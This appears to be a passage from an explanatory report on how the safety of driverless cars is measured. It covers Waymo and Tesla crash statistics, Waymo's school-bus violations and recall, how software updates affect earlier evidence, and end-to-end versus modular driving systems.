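Less severe crashes are far more common than fatal ones. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.23 crashes with a suspected serious injury per million miles. By the same formula, 13 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Inferring a lower death rate from this result also requires assuming that automated cars cause deaths and injuries in the same proportion as human drivers do. That assumption may not hold, because a system could avoid nearly all ordinary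 crashes and still, very occasionally, fail to detect a stationary lorry at motorway speed.

### What the fleets have shown

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison of the company's cars with human drivers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval roughly 40% to 99%). Waymo had two such crashes, while the benchmark implies about 13. The team counted crashes regardless of fault, matched the human data to the same cities and road types, and corrected for minor crashes that people never report.

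Insurance claims provide a partial check on those choices. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Liability claims measure crashes for which the car was responsible and don't depend on police reports. Waymo staff took part in both studies, so neither is fully independent, but two large differences from such different data would be hard to dismiss.

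Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that no fleet has driven far enough to support claims about deaths. Ordinary drivers would have had a 54% chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death. The death rate also depends on how a single crash is counted. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other cars died. Counting that death over the same 56.7 million miles gives Waymo a rate of 1.8 per 100 million miles, above the human average, and leaving it out gives zero, but neither rate is very informative.

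The injury figures have other limits. A taxi with no passenger has fewer people in it to injure, which lowers its injury rate per mile even if it drives no better. The results also cover only the cities, speeds and weather in which Waymo chose to operate.

Tesla's published figures are much weaker evidence about automation. In late 2025 the company reported about 5 million miles per major collision with its supervised driving software, against about 700,000 for the average American driver. But a person supervises the software and takes over when it errs, so the figure measures the driver and software together. Drivers also decide when to switch it on. Transport researcher Noah Goodall found that adjusting earlier figures for Tesla's Autopilot by road type and driver age removed most or all of its apparent advantage.

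### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Waymo changed the software in November, and in December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The district reported further violations after the November change.

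By then the fleet had driven over 100 million miles. The buses' own cameras detected the cases in Austin. None had injured anyone, so they didn't affect the crash statistics. The European Commission's indicator would probably have missed them too, since a car that slowly passes a stopped bus can keep plenty of distance from the vehicle ahead.

Designers of driverless cars for American streets know about school buses, so this was a known scenario in ISO 21448's terms. Presumably Waymo's tests contained too few of the variations that matter, such as meeting a bus from a driveway, or stopping for one and then deciding when to move again. A safety case claiming that the car stops for school buses would have been wrong even though the evidence on crashes was good. It took an outsider with different data to discover the problem, which is a strong argument for giving regulators and cities access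 to more than crash reports.

### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks. Each version covers 8 million miles, so a record of 275 million miles spans 34 versions. That record is evidence about the average version, and perhaps about the company's ability to release safe ones, but the newest version could be much worse. If it caused ten times as many deaths per mile as human drivers, the fleet would still have a 42% chance of causing no deaths before the next update.

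Throwing away all earlier evidence after every update would be too strict, because most updates leave most driving unchanged. Let $d$ be the share of miles on which the new version acts differently from the old one, and $r$ the death rate on those miles. Then

$$\text{new death rate}\ \le\ \text{old death rate}+d\,r .$$

If the old and new versions of the software drive differently on 0.1% of miles, and those miles are at most 100 times as deadly as average human driving, the update adds at most a tenth of the human death rate. Engineers can estimate the share of miles on which the versions differ by running the new software on recorded drives. They have much less evidence about how deadly those miles are, because they are often difficult miles, which may be why the engineers changed the software.

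Recorded drives also stop being reliable once the new version acts differently from the recorded car. If the new version brakes earlier, the other cars in the recording carry on as if it hadn't. From that point the engineers need a simulator that predicts how other drivers would react, and the credibility of the update depends on that of the simulator.

A rule that required extensive new evidence for every update would delay repairs. Waymo's first fix for the school buses was incomplete, and children were better off with a quick second attempt than with a year-long approval process. It seems sensible to scale the new evidence to the size of the change in behaviour, and the UN group has listed update thresholds as a topic for its next phase.

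### End-to-end or modular

How much an update can change depends on how engineers have divided the software. In a modular system, one part reports the positions of cars and people, another predicts their movements, and a third plans the route between them. Each part may be a neural network. An end-to-end system uses a single network instead.

One argument for end-to-end driving is that modular systems discard useful information between modules. If the perception module reports only a pedestrian's position and speed, the planner can't use the fact that she is looking at her phone. The best possible planner given the whole image is at least as good as the best possible planner given only the summary. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on self-driving, also argued that many driving decisions are hard to write as rules. His example was a large puddle that the car could avoid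 by briefly entering the oncoming lane. Whether it should depends on the view ahead and the depth of the water, and he argued that a network can learn such judgements from human drivers. He also claimed that a single network has a more predictable running time, because it takes the same time in every scene, while modular software may slow down when a street is crowded.

The argument about information applies to the best possible planner, which training may not find. In 2016 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which sells modular driving systems, described problems in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training the parts separately. Separate training can use labels for each intermediate step, while end-to-end training uses only whether the final answer was right. The result is for problems they constructed and may not apply to driving.

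Ordinary benchmarks can also overstate how well an end-to-end network drives. In 2023, researchers found that a small network given only the car's own recent motion, with no camera input, predicted the recorded driver's path about as well as leading end-to-end systems on a popular test. Most of the recordings showed cars going roughly straight. The test compared predicted paths with recorded ones and never put the network in control of a car, so the scores could not show that the network lacked camera input.

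The strongest advantage of modular systems is that they make crashes easier to investigate. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, investigators found in the logs that the software had classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier path and so failed to predict that she would cross. Engineers could fix that fault. An end-to-end network can also output a list of detected objects, but its steering need not depend on the list, so the car may ignore a pedestrian on the list.

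Interfaces between modules also limit how far a change spreads. If engineers retrain only the traffic-sign detector, a proof about the braking controller still holds for the same inputs. In a single network, changing any weight might affect braking unrelated to signs, so engineers have to retest every behaviour. A modular design moves the specification problem to the boundary of the perception module, but engineers still can't prove that network correct because they lack a definition of a pedestrian to check it against.

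In October 2026 Japan told the UN group that end-to-end systems may respond more flexibly and need less detailed maps, which would make them cheaper to deploy. It was also concerned that their decisions are hard to understand, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the root cause of an accident is hard to find. It proposed identifying the issues before deciding on specific requirements.

Reproducibility is the least convincing of these as an objection to the design itself, because a frozen end-to-end network with fixed arithmetic is as deterministic as a modular system. In practice, a maker may not have stored the full camera recording from before a crash, which takes far more space than a log of detected objects. Better recording would solve that problem, but finding the cause of the crash is harder because even a perfect replay shows only that the network would act the same way again.

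Driving records don't yet show which architecture is safer. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that their supervised driving software had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. Waymo's structured system passed stopped school buses. Both kinds of software broke well-known traffic rules, and the two companies differ in sensors, maps, supervision and places of operation, so comparing their crash rates can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

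Meanwhile, designs are converging on learned driving systems paired with a separate safety check. Waymo reported in 2025 that traffic prediction and planning improved predictably as computation grew, using larger networks trained on up to 500,000 hours of driving. This result favours learning more of the task. Yet the system Waymo described that December still used explicit objects and road layouts between its parts, which were trained together, and had a separate check on the planned path. Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia announced a car in January 2026 that runs an end-to-end network beside a conventional safety system. Such a check can enforce written rules, such as keeping a minimum gap or stopping at a red light, if its own sensors and software recognise the situation, but it can't judge situations the rules don't cover, such as how to handle a puddle.
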